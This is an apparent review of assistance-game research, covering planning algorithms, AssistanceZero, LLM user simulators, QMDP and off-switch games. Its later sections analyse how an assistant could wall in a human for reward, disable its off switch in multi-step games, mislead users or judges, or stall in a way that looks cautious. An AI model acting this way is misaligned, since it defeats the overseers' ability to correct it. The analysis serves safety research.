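An exact belief is a table with one probability for each goal. To update it, the assistant has to predict how a person with each goal would have behaved, which usually means solving a separate planning problem for each goal. The planner also needs a larger table of the value of each plan for every combination of world state and goal. Doubling the number of goals doubles the size of both tables and, in the reduction to a POMDP, squares the number of decision rules that the planner has to evaluate for the human.

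Gridworlds keep the number of states small. A player on a five-by-five board can stand in only 25 places, and the designer knows exactly where each move leads. But the tasks are artificial. Laidlaw and colleagues call the goals in these systems unrealistic and give collecting lemons or gemstones as examples.

### The 2018 Bellman update

Malik and colleagues made the first large reduction in the computation needed for planning. Their method changes one step of value iteration, a standard way to solve a POMDP by working backwards from the last turn.

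Value iteration builds conditional plans, each consisting of an action to take now and a further plan for each observation the assistant might make next. For each plan, the planner stores an α-vector, which lists the plan's value from each hidden state. In the kitchen game, a hidden state is what is on the counter together with the recipe the person wants. The assistant values a plan at the average of the entries in its α-vector, weighted by the probability the assistant assigns to each hidden state. The Bellman update computes the α-vectors for one turn from those for the next turn.

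In the original reduction, every plan also included a decision rule for the human, and the planner tried every such table. Malik and colleagues saw that it didn't have to. The human knows her goal, so once the planner has fixed what the assistant will do in response to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action directly. Their update goes as follows:

1. Take a plan σ for the assistant, made up of a first action a_R and a continuation v(a_H) for each action a_H the human might take.
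2. For each hidden state s and each human action, look up what the continuation is worth in the states that could come next: Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_v(a_H)(s′), summed over s′.
3. Assume that she takes the action with the highest Q_H.
4. Store the plan's value, α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max Q_H(s, a_H, σ), where R(s) is the reward in state s.
5. Discard any plan that is not the best one under some belief, and move back one turn.

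Consider the two-recipe kitchen with two turns to go and an empty counter. One plan for the assistant is to add meat now. On the second turn it adds bread if she did nothing or added tomatoes, adds tomatoes if she added bread, and does nothing if she added meat. With γ = 0.9, step 2 gives these values:

| Her first action | She wants a sandwich | She wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 |
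| Bread | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 0.9 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |

The highest number in each column shows what she will do. She waits if she wants a sandwich and adds bread or tomatoes if she wants soup, and this plan gets her the right meal in both cases. The planner computed eight numbers, where the older method would have tried 16 tables. With ten recipes, the planner would compute 40 numbers and the older method would try about a million tables. The number of two-step plans in the two-recipe kitchen falls from over a billion to 1,024.

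Malik and colleagues proved that the new update still finds an optimal solution, since it never discards the human's best action. It cuts the time and memory for each step of value iteration by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. The update can also handle a human who makes mistakes if the planner replaces the maximum in step 4 with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. This works for any model in which the human's choice probabilities depend only on her Q-values, including the Boltzmann model.

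### What the speed-up bought

Malik and colleagues timed both versions on kitchens with two ingredients, on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The number of two-step plans roughly explains the pattern. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, so the standard update has 27 joint actions for two recipes and 81 for three. That makes about 530,000 two-step plans for two recipes and 43 million for three, an 81-fold increase, and the measured time rose 89-fold. A fourth recipe would make about 3.5 billion plans. The modified update has 81 two-step plans for any number of recipes.

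Each extra ingredient makes the problem harder for both versions because it gives both players another action. With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. For bigger kitchens, Malik and colleagues built their update into approximate solvers, which consider only a sample of beliefs or possible futures. These handled seven ingredients, and one of the kitchens they solved had about 10 billion states. In a second test, a person and a Mars rover took turns driving across a five-by-five grid to collect rocks whose scientific value only the person knew. The adapted solver found a policy within two hours when each could move two squares per turn. The standard solvers ran out of memory almost immediately.

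One of these kitchen games had 10 billion states, but none had more than six recipes as possible goals. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 participants cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected them to teach and one that interpreted their actions as if they were cooking alone. Every game lasted two turns, because longer games needed an approximate solver whose solutions might vary in quality. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching, but it made the right dish significantly more often only when there were five recipes. The experimenters had also told participants which robot was which, so the study doesn't show that people teach without being prompted.

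Assistants that keep an explicit belief are still mostly confined to small problems. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes planning over beliefs as too slow to do while a robot is running, even with the 2018 update, and demonstrates its own method on two goals. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) studies an assistant that can only make suggestions. The assistant keeps a belief about how the user behaves and how often she accepts advice. At each step, it samples possible users from this belief, finds the best policy for each and suggests an action from the mixture.

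The belief is useful because the best plan for the task can be bad advice when the user might not follow it. In one of Dieckow and Murena's examples, going right twice earns 1, going right and then left loses 1, and going left at the start earns a safe 0.5. Without advice, the user goes left at the start and would choose at random on the right-hand branch. If she accepts each suggestion with probability α, an assistant that always suggests going right gives her an expected reward of (1 − α)/2 + α², which is less than 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and one half. Dieckow and Murena tested their method only in a toy gridworld, and they say the main bottleneck is that it may have to compute new policies at every step.

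Better theory has not removed the need to list the goals either. The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run in time polynomial in the number of goals, a large improvement on exponential time, but they still rely on a computer being able to go through the goals one by one.

### A building game with 10^400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2025. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the blueprint. The world is an 11×10×10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. Players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Together, these options give more than 20,000 possible actions, although few are valid at any moment. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

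The blueprints come from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank many of the houses to fit the grid, trained the assistant on some and tested it on others. They estimate that there are around 10^400 possible goals. No computer could store a probability for each, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

The reward is based on edit distance, the smallest number of place and break actions needed to turn the current structure into the blueprint. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, whichever player takes it. Some help requires little information about the goal. The assistant can dig out a foundation once it sees the person mark the outline, but it can't add the final decorations without knowing what they are.

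To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the human's policy as a neural network that imitates recorded players. This turns the game into an ordinary POMDP, but the simulated human, like the one in Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, does not choose its actions to teach the assistant.

### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

The first algorithm tried was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it had access to the blueprint. Without the blueprint, it produced an assistant that built 0% of the house, and the simulated human took 203 actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

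Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the assistant learns to do almost nothing because its reward is noisy. The assistant receives the reward for its own actions and for the human's, which it controls only indirectly. It is also unsure of the goal, so even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. Over hundreds of steps, these effects hide the benefit of any single action. The clearest signal early in training is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, so the assistant learns to avoid both.

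Three changes helped a little. Removing the network's memory raised the assistant's share of the house to 2.2%. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions raised it to 3.5%. Adding a training signal for placing the right type of block raised it to 7.2%.

Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions "could be dangerous", because the assistant might stop the human from acting so that it can take the actions itself. Suppose 100 blocks remain and each player would place 50. If the assistant walled the person in and placed 80 blocks alone, its reward would rise from 50 to 80, but the house would be 20 blocks short. Under the shared reward, the same behaviour would lower the assistant's reward by 20. The altered reward also violates the first premise of the off-switch theorem. If the person stops the assistant and finishes the house herself,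 the house is just as good, but the assistant receives no further reward.

The paper raises this as a possibility but does not report observing it. It uses the altered reward only for PPO, where the change made training slightly easier. A developer who looked only at the share of the house built would have counted the change as an improvement.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the superhuman chess and Go program, which chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates many possible continuations, focusing on the promising ones. Each simulation requires the state that each action leads to and the reward it brings. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a goal that the assistant can't see.

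AssistanceZero fills in both with predictions. It uses a neural network that takes in the history of the game so far and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head suggests which assistant actions are worth trying.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward-parameter head gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

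Each simulation starts from the current history. The search picks an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations, or one that it has rarely tried but to which the policy head gives a high probability. It draws a human action from the human-action head, uses the rules of the game to work out the next state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. The simulation repeats these steps until it reaches a history that the search has not visited, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The search then uses the result to update its estimates for the earlier actions. The assistant runs 100 simulations per decision in training and 20 in evaluation, about as many as an older graphics card can run in real time.

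The reward-parameter head replaces the belief. With 1,100 locations and ten block types, it outputs 11,000 probabilities instead of 10^400. This works because the reward is a sum over individual blocks. To estimate the immediate reward for placing stone at some location, the assistant only needs the probability that stone belongs there. If that probability is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Considering only immediate reward, the assistant should place a block whenever the probability that it belongs there is above 0.5.

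Separate probabilities can't show which blocks go together. If a house is equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the head will give brick and wood equal chances at every location, as it would if a separate coin flip decided each block's material. AssistanceZero partly makes up for this by recomputing all the probabilities after each action, including actions it imagines during search. One brick in a wall can therefore change its predictions for the whole wall. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one of the top blocks, and the assistant then removed the others.

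The network learns these probabilities from simulated games, in which the true blueprint is available for training. The training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so the head approximates the result of Bayes' rule without applying it. This approximation depends on the houses and the simulated human used in training, and may not hold for others. The head also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, which Laidlaw and colleagues countered by penalising it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18%. Without memory, the assistant made slightly more mistakes than correct changes.

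AssistanceZero also reduces the noise that made PPO fail. It splits each predicted reward into a part for the human's action and a part for the assistant's. It estimates the assistant's part from the probabilities before the imagined human action, so random variation in that action doesn't affect the estimate. The two parts add up to the full shared reward on average, so the assistant's objective doesn't change.

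### Results with simulated and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with the imitation-based human on 1,000 episodes, using houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

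The trained assistant did just as well when it skipped the search and chose actions directly from its policy head, so the search mattered only during training.

They then trained a new assistant with a more realistic simulated human that combined imitation with planning, and compared it with two assistants based on imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. The second started from this model and learned to copy an experienced player who had helped people build without seeing the blueprint. These two assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, respectively, while AssistanceZero built 26.0% and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179.

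The copying assistant learned from only nine recorded episodes of expert help, so its poor result is weak evidence about what imitation could achieve with plenty of data. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF. They argue that people would find it hard to rate single actions in this game, since more than half of them are just movement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that solving an assistance game works better than RLHF, the method it is meant to replace.

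In the human study, 16 participants each built one house five times. The first build was for practice. They did the other four in varying order: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They weren't told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the copying assistant at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study's design supports the result, because the houses were new to the assistant, the participants were real people rather than the simulated human it had trained with, and the varying order limited the effect of practice. But the sample was small, and all the participants had the same kind of task.

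### What stayed fixed, and what nobody measured

The 10^400 goals are all arrangements of blocks. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant had learned what sort of house to expect. It was also built to assume the correct form of reward, in which every person wants to match a blueprint exactly and every block counts equally. No goal in the set describes a person who would accept any pleasant house, cares more about the front door than the back wall, or changes her mind halfway through. The search also used the known rules of the game to compute each next state.

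AssistanceZero therefore shows that an assistant can handle a vast number of goals if the reward breaks down into small parts that it can predict separately, but not that it can handle uncertainty about what kind of thing the person wants. Predicting 11,000 probabilities is enough for blueprints because edit distance is a sum over blocks. A person's opinion of an essay or a medical plan doesn't obviously break down this way.

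The experiments also left most of the safety claims untested. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much of the house the pair completed, how many actions the human took, how much the assistant built and what participants thought of it. The game has no off switch, and the players can't ask each other questions because they communicate only through what they build. Participants were impressed by how well the assistant learned from corrections, but that doesn't show that it defers to them. When someone breaks a block, the assistant treats it as evidence about the blueprint and then does whatever it now predicts will score best, so a confident enough assistant could put the block back. Counting how often it did so, and how that changed with its confidence, would have tested deference directly.

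### Language models with hidden goals

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a plan for applying the method to language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, given the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Anything that can be described in words could be a goal, so designers would no longer need a fixed format such as a grid of blocks.

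In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants in a setting with nearly this structure. They took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and had a language model summarise what each user was trying to achieve. A simulated user sees this summary, but the assistant doesn't, and the two talk for up to five turns. Two judge models that also see the summary then score the conversation, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to score higher.

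Only the simulated user differed between training runs. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a language model told to role-play a user was no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51% of comparisons. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. A larger role-playing model didn't help, but a larger version of the simulator trained on real messages did. The gap between the two trained assistants was largest in creative writing and role-play. There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where the answer depends less on the user's preferences.

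In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had already found that models trained as assistants simulate users poorly, and that better assistants do this worse. When playing users, these models tend to be cooperative and well organised, whereas real people leave things out and reveal what they want gradually. Naous and colleagues trained a model on the users' side of about 344,000 conversations and had it bring maths and coding problems to OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 57.4% with this model, compared with 74.6% when an assistant model played the user. Testing an assistant with a simulated user can therefore make it look considerably more capable than it would be with a real one.

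The clearest evidence on asking questions comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026). They removed up to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description. It then wrote its own description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. When it could ask one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask any, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

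The skill carried over to people in a study with 76 participants, who each tried to recreate a picture by describing it and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and the resulting pictures were closer to the original. The questions and answers were longer, but the rounds took less time.

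These results support part of the claim that an assistant in an assistance game will seek information when it is unsure. The assistant learned which questions to ask, but during training it had to ask a set number of them, so it never learned when asking was worthwhile. When Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained assistants decide when to stop, the assistants generally asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details. The human study didn't test this decision, because the assistant asked a question every turn until the participant stopped or reached the limit of 15. The participants also had a fixed picture in front of them, whereas people often work out what they want as they go.

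*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) gives an "oracle" assistant access to a simulated user's mental state, then trains an ordinary assistant to imitate the oracle's replies without that access. This can teach the ordinary assistant to pick up on hints about what a user needs. But the oracle has little reason to ask for information it already has, so its replies are a poor guide to when an assistant without that information should ask.

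The source of the reward matters too. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a simulated user that privately rates each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 before writing its next message. These ratings may make the simulated user more realistic, but an assistant trained on them would be rewarded for approval, as in RLHF, and could gain by misleading the user. Having a judge that knows the hidden goal assign the reward removes some of this incentive, because misleading the user no longer earns reward by itself. The assistant could still gain by misleading the judge, a risk absent from the original assistance game, which has no judge.

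Writing goals as text also makes the assistant's uncertainty harder to inspect. AssistanceZero outputs a probability for every block, so a designer can check how sure it is. The language models trained by Suh and colleagues and by Pranav M R and colleagues produce no such list, so any uncertainty about the goal stays inside the network. Neither study tested whether the assistant would stop when told to. In the image experiments, the assistant acts on its best guess as soon as the user stops answering, so it never encounters a case in which it should do nothing.

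## Short planning horizons

A question costs something now and pays off only after the answer arrives, so an assistant has to plan ahead to see that asking is worthwhile. Most working systems limit how far ahead they plan. The phrase "short horizon" can refer to any of three simplifications:

- **A short assistant horizon.** The assistant looks only a few steps ahead when it chooses its own actions.
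- **A short human horizon.** The human model assumes that the person looks only a few steps ahead, which changes what the assistant infers from her behaviour.
- **A short interaction.** The game itself ends after one exchange, as the off-switch game does.

A system can have one of these short horizons without the others. For example, a navigation app can plan the whole route while assuming that drivers think carefully about only the next ten turns.

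### The QMDP approximation

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a popular way to shorten the assistant's horizon. Their approximation, QMDP, treats all uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next action. In an assistance game, where the hidden part of the world is the goal θ, it works as follows:

1. For each possible goal, solve the ordinary planning problem in which the assistant knows the goal. This gives Q(s, a; θ), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting perfectly for goal θ.
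2. Average these values over the assistant's current belief b: Q_QMDP(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ), summed over θ.
3. Take the action with the highest average, update the belief by Bayes' rule after seeing what the human does, and repeat.

The planner needs much less computation because it solves one ordinary problem per goal and ignores how its belief might change. It stores one α-vector per action, which makes four in the two-recipe kitchen. Even the improved exact method has to evaluate 1,024 two-step plans there.

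QMDP's value estimates are optimistic. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that they are an upper bound on the true value. An assistant that will soon learn the goal whatever it does can always do at least as well as one that won't.

To see the effect of this optimism, suppose an assistant thinks its user is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Serving the right drink gives a reward of 1, serving the wrong one gives −1, and either ends the game. The assistant can ask which drink she wants, which gives a reward of −0.2 and reveals the answer. It can also wait, which gives a reward of 0 and no information. Delay has a negligible effect on the total reward.

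| Action | True value | QMDP's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serve a drink now | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait | At most 0.8, by asking later | 1 |

A full planner asks, which carries a penalty of 0.2, then serves the right drink for a total reward of 0.8. QMDP gives waiting a value of 1 because it assumes that the assistant will know the right drink on the next turn whatever it does now, so the assistant waits. On the next turn its belief is still split evenly between the two drinks, so the calculation gives the same result and it waits again. It waits forever and earns nothing, which is no better than serving a drink at random.

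Discounting future reward more heavily doesn't make the assistant ask. With a discount factor γ, QMDP assigns a value of γ to waiting and γ − 0.2 to asking, so waiting is always better by 0.2. Removing the option to wait does make the assistant ask, but not because the answer is useful. If the assistant could also ask a question in a language the user doesn't speak, with a penalty of only 0.1, QMDP would assign that question a value of 0.9 when γ = 1, and the assistant would ask it instead.

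QMDP undermines the claim that an assistant seeks information when it is unsure what the person wants. That claim relies on answers improving the assistant's later choices. QMDP treats those choices as already perfect, so the assistant never has a reason to give up reward to learn. It still updates its belief, and it may learn a lot from a user who volunteers information, but any reduction in its uncertainty is "merely incidental", as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) puts it.

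The same flaw can look like caution. A cautious assistant that is unsure about serving a drink should hold off and check with the person. This one holds off but never checks, so someone testing it for rash actions would find none and could miss the problem.

### Why designers use it anyway

QMDP works well when information arrives without the robot having to ask for it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses it for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, in one case to pick up a bite of food from a plate. The system has to infer which bite the person wants, and every joystick movement provides evidence. An earlier paper on the system, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), acknowledges that QMDP "never tries to gather information" but gives three reasons for using it anyway. The user provides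 input continuously, frequent questions would frustrate users, and QMDP is fast enough to react to the joystick even though the arm's positions and movements are continuous.

Javdani and colleagues compared their QMDP system with a standard method that first predicts the user's goal and helps only once it is confident. On the feeding task, the standard method took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident and helped only 31% of the time. The QMDP system helped from the start by turning the fork the right way and moving towards all the bites at once. Users finished sooner with the QMDP system and needed less joystick input, both on this task and on a simpler grasping task. They preferred it for feeding but showed no significant preference for grasping.

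In a third experiment, a person and a robot wrapped gifts together. With the QMDP system, people spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot. The results for total time were mixed, because a robot that has settled on one goal can use a better motion planner.

QMDP keeps one benefit of uncertainty, the assistant's preference for actions that are good for several goals. It also avoids a danger of full planning, where an assistant that values information might push the arm towards the wrong bite to see how hard the user pushes back. Javdani and colleagues consider it an advantage that their system never opposes the user to gather information. Seeking information improves safety only if the assistant does it in ways that people accept.

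*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applied QMDP to an assistance game with language. In one of the paper's two test settings, a person wants one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. It infers her goal from her movements and a single, often ambiguous instruction. In one problem, she asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. The assistant opens one of them because it leads to both of the gems she might want. Across 30 such problems, 97% of the keys and doors the assistant chose were right, and it chose 97% of the right ones. One hundred people given the same problems scored 83% and 85%.

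These problems don't show what the assistant loses by never asking questions, because it had no way to ask them. The person gave one instruction, and the assistant then fixed its belief and acted on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that in many settings an assistant is uncertain enough to need clarifying questions, and that asking them would require planning over beliefs instead of using QMDP.

Replacing QMDP with a planner that considers future beliefs may not be enough if the planner has little time. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) examines POMCP, which estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. With unlimited time, POMCP gathers information exactly when it should. With limited time, it spends most of its simulations on actions that bring quick rewards, and asking a question delays the reward. In the drinks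 example, asking and then serving a random drink earns −0.2 on average, while serving a random drink immediately earns 0. Asking looks worse until the planner has simulated enough futures to find that it should serve whichever drink the user names.

### When one step is enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) describes a class of assistance games in which QMDP's assumption is true. In these games the human's next move can reveal her goal, so planning one uncertain step ahead solves the whole game. The paper starts from the failure in the block-building example, where a robot that is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape builds it whatever the person does.

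The person and the robot have one block each left to add. Call the shape she wants A, which needs both blocks at the side, and the other shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Let b be the robot's prior probability for A, let k be the number of best moves for someone who wants A, and let m be the number for someone who wants B. If the robot expects a perfectly rational person who picks evenly among those moves, its belief in A after seeing a side block is

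m b / (m b + k (1 − b))

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. A less rational person would provide weaker evidence, and a more rational one is impossible, so no assumption about her rationality can raise the robot's belief further. The robot builds A only if the ceiling is above one half, which requires b > k/(k + m), or 1/3 here, since k = 1 and m = 2.

The threshold of 1/3 is specific to this example. If someone who wanted B had four equally good moves, a side block would be stronger evidence for A and the threshold would be 1/5. If the two goals had identical sets of best moves, her move would give no evidence about her goal and the threshold would be 1/2. A ceiling appears whenever every sensible move for one goal is also sensible for another.

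A pragmatic robot can get past the ceiling. It works out what her move means in four steps:

1. It predicts how a person would act if she were alone.
2. It imagines a naive robot that interprets her moves this way and usually, but not always, chooses the better response.
3. It works out which move a person would choose if she were dealing with the naive robot.
4. It interprets the real person's move as one chosen in this way.

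Suppose b is 0.1, each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1. If the imagined robot has a β of 1, the person's moves have these values in step 3:

| Her move | If she wants A | If she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants B would do equally well with either move if she were alone. With the naive robot, she does better by placing a block on top, because that rules out A and makes the robot less likely to get the last block wrong. A perfectly rational person who wants B therefore always places her block on top, so a block placed on the side shows that the person wants A. The robot's belief in A rises from 10% to 100% in a single step, whereas the ceiling would have limited it to 18%.

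The "one round" in the paper's title refers to this reasoning, in which each player responds once to the other's predicted behaviour. In general, one round of reasoning need not give the best pair of policies. Lazarski and Fisac prove that it does in games they call action-separable, which meet two conditions:

- **Every goal has its own signal.** The moves that the person in step 3 would choose for one goal are never ones she would choose for another.
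- **Signalling is free.** After the signal, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

No pair of policies can earn more reward than a pair in which both players know the goal. In an action-separable game, the person can reveal her goal immediately without losing any reward, so the pair earns this maximum however long the game lasts. Checking the conditions and finding the signals takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

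Few large problems will meet these conditions. Each goal needs at least one move of its own, so the Minecraft building game, which has vastly more goals than moves, fails the first condition. The game with paperclips and staples fails the second, because a person who is nearly indifferent has to give up a little value to show it. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only on the two block shapes, and they leave to future work games in which a move narrows down the goals without identifying a single one.

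The method also requires the person to respond reliably to small differences in value. In the table, a side block raises the robot's belief in A above one half only if someone who wants B would choose an option worth 1.76 over one worth 1.56 at least 89% of the time. If the imagined robot is five times as decisive, the two values differ by only about 0.003, and she would have to be sensitive to that difference.

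The robot does even worse if it expects her to signal and she doesn't. Suppose the prior is accurate, so 90% of people want B, and everyone acts as if alone. Half of those who want B place a side block, which the robot takes to mean A, so it builds the wrong shape 45% of the time. The robot with the inference ceiling fails only for the 10% who want A. Lazarski and Fisac reply to this kind of objection that their robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, regardless of how accurate its human model is. That is true for someone who has learned the signals. She can get either shape from their robot, but she can't get A from the robot with the inference ceiling, however well she understands it. A first-time user doesn't know that the signals exist, so for her the extra control wouldn't make up for the more frequent failures.

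### Modelling people who plan a few steps ahead

The largest test of a short human horizon comes from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which describes a system that infers what drivers care about from the routes they choose. The road network has 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the training data is about 110 million trips. The system learns a reward for every stretch, and Google Maps then recommends the route with the highest total.

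To learn from a trip, the system needs a model of how a driver with given preferences would have driven. The standard full-horizon model, maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt), gives every possible route to the destination a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This allows for imperfect choices at every turn, but it takes a lot of computation on a large map. The alternative that takes the least computation assumes that drivers always follow the single best route, which a fast search algorithm can find, but it fits noisy real behaviour poorly.

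The paper's method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), uses the detailed model for the first H steps and the cheap one after that:

1. Find the best route to the destination from every stretch of road, using the current estimate of the rewards.
2. Work back H steps from those values. At each step, the value of a place is log Σ exp(Q), summed over the possible turns, which gives some weight to every turn and most to the best ones.
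3. Predict a driver who chooses each of the next H turns with probability proportional to exp(Q) and then follows the best route exactly.
4. Compare the prediction with the real trip and adjust the rewards to bring them closer.

MacGlashan and Littman's earlier limited-horizon method assumed no reward beyond the horizon. On a long trip, a driver modelled that way would have no reason to head for her destination until it was within the horizon. RHIP uses a planner that needs little computation to estimate the value of reaching the destination from the edge of the detailed model's horizon.

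Setting H to 0, 1 or infinity recovers three older methods, so the horizon can be compared across them. With the same type of reward model, they matched this share of car trips exactly in nine metropolitan areas:

| Human model | H | Trips matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning (a variant) | 0 | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 1 | 49.9% |
| RHIP | Intermediate | 50.3% |
| MaxEnt | Infinite | 50.1% |

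In a separate comparison of horizons, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt. The final worldwide system, which used RHIP and a reward model with 360 million parameters, matched 15.9% more car trips than Google's hand-tuned baseline.

The paper suggests that H = 10 is more accurate because it is closer to how people think: they may consider every option nearby and rely on approximations further ahead. The evidence for this is thin, though the gain in speed is much clearer. Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from allowing for noise in a single step. The advantage over an infinite horizon is only about 0.2 percentage points, and the table's threshold for significance is p < 0.122 rather than the usual 0.05. MaxEnt also had trouble converging when rewards came close to zero, a problem that RHIP provably avoids at any finite H, so MaxEnt's slightly lower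 accuracy may come from training difficulties rather than an inaccurate model of drivers.

Other systems limit the human's horizon purely to save computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues estimate the value of the human's actions by searching only near her current position, and reuse the results as she moves.

The assumed planning horizon matters for safety because it affects what a system infers from a person's mistakes. Suppose a driver takes a turn that leads to a traffic jam 20 turns later. If the model assumes she planned the whole route, the turn is evidence that she doesn't mind traffic, but if it assumes she plans only ten turns ahead, the turn could also mean that she didn't foresee the jam. Short horizons can also undermine oversight, because the off-switch theorem requires a person's approval to track what an action is worth to her, and someone who looks only a few steps ahead may approve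 an action that causes harm later.

### Off switches over several steps

The off-switch theorem also depends on the interaction being short. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worry that, with more time, an assistant might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know elsewhere and then decide for itself. They leave the sequential game to future work.

The first hotel booking, worth between −40 and 60 to the user, shows how this could happen. If she is perfectly rational, asking her is worth 18. No policy can do better, because the pair would get the same value if the assistant knew her preferences exactly. So in a longer game the assistant still loses nothing by leaving the switch alone. But if it could learn the same thing by reading her messages, disabling the switch and reading them would also be worth 18, and the assistant would no longer strictly prefer to leave her in control.

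Now suppose she gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. Leaving the decision to her is worth 0.6 × 0.98 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.02 × 20, or about 17.5. Disabling the switch and reading her messages is still worth 18, provided the messages are reliable and reading them doesn't reduce the payoff. The second step therefore gives the assistant a reason to disable the switch, whereas in the one-step game it would have deferred to her, since booking without asking is worth only 10.

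This problem is worse with QMDP, because it can arise even without the other source of information. A QMDP assistant expects to know her preferences on the next turn whatever happens, so it values disabling the switch and waiting at 18. It would therefore disable the switch if she made any mistakes at all. It would then learn nothing and keep waiting, as in the drinks example. The one-step theorem doesn't rule this out, because in that game an assistant that bypasses the switch has to act immediately.

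### Single-turn and multi-turn training of language models

Developers of language models also choose a horizon when they decide what to reward. In single-turn training, the assistant writes one reply to a recorded conversation and receives a score for it. In multi-turn training, it continues the conversation with a simulated user before receiving a score. Suh and colleagues used multi-turn training for their assistants, with a five-turn limit that covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat.

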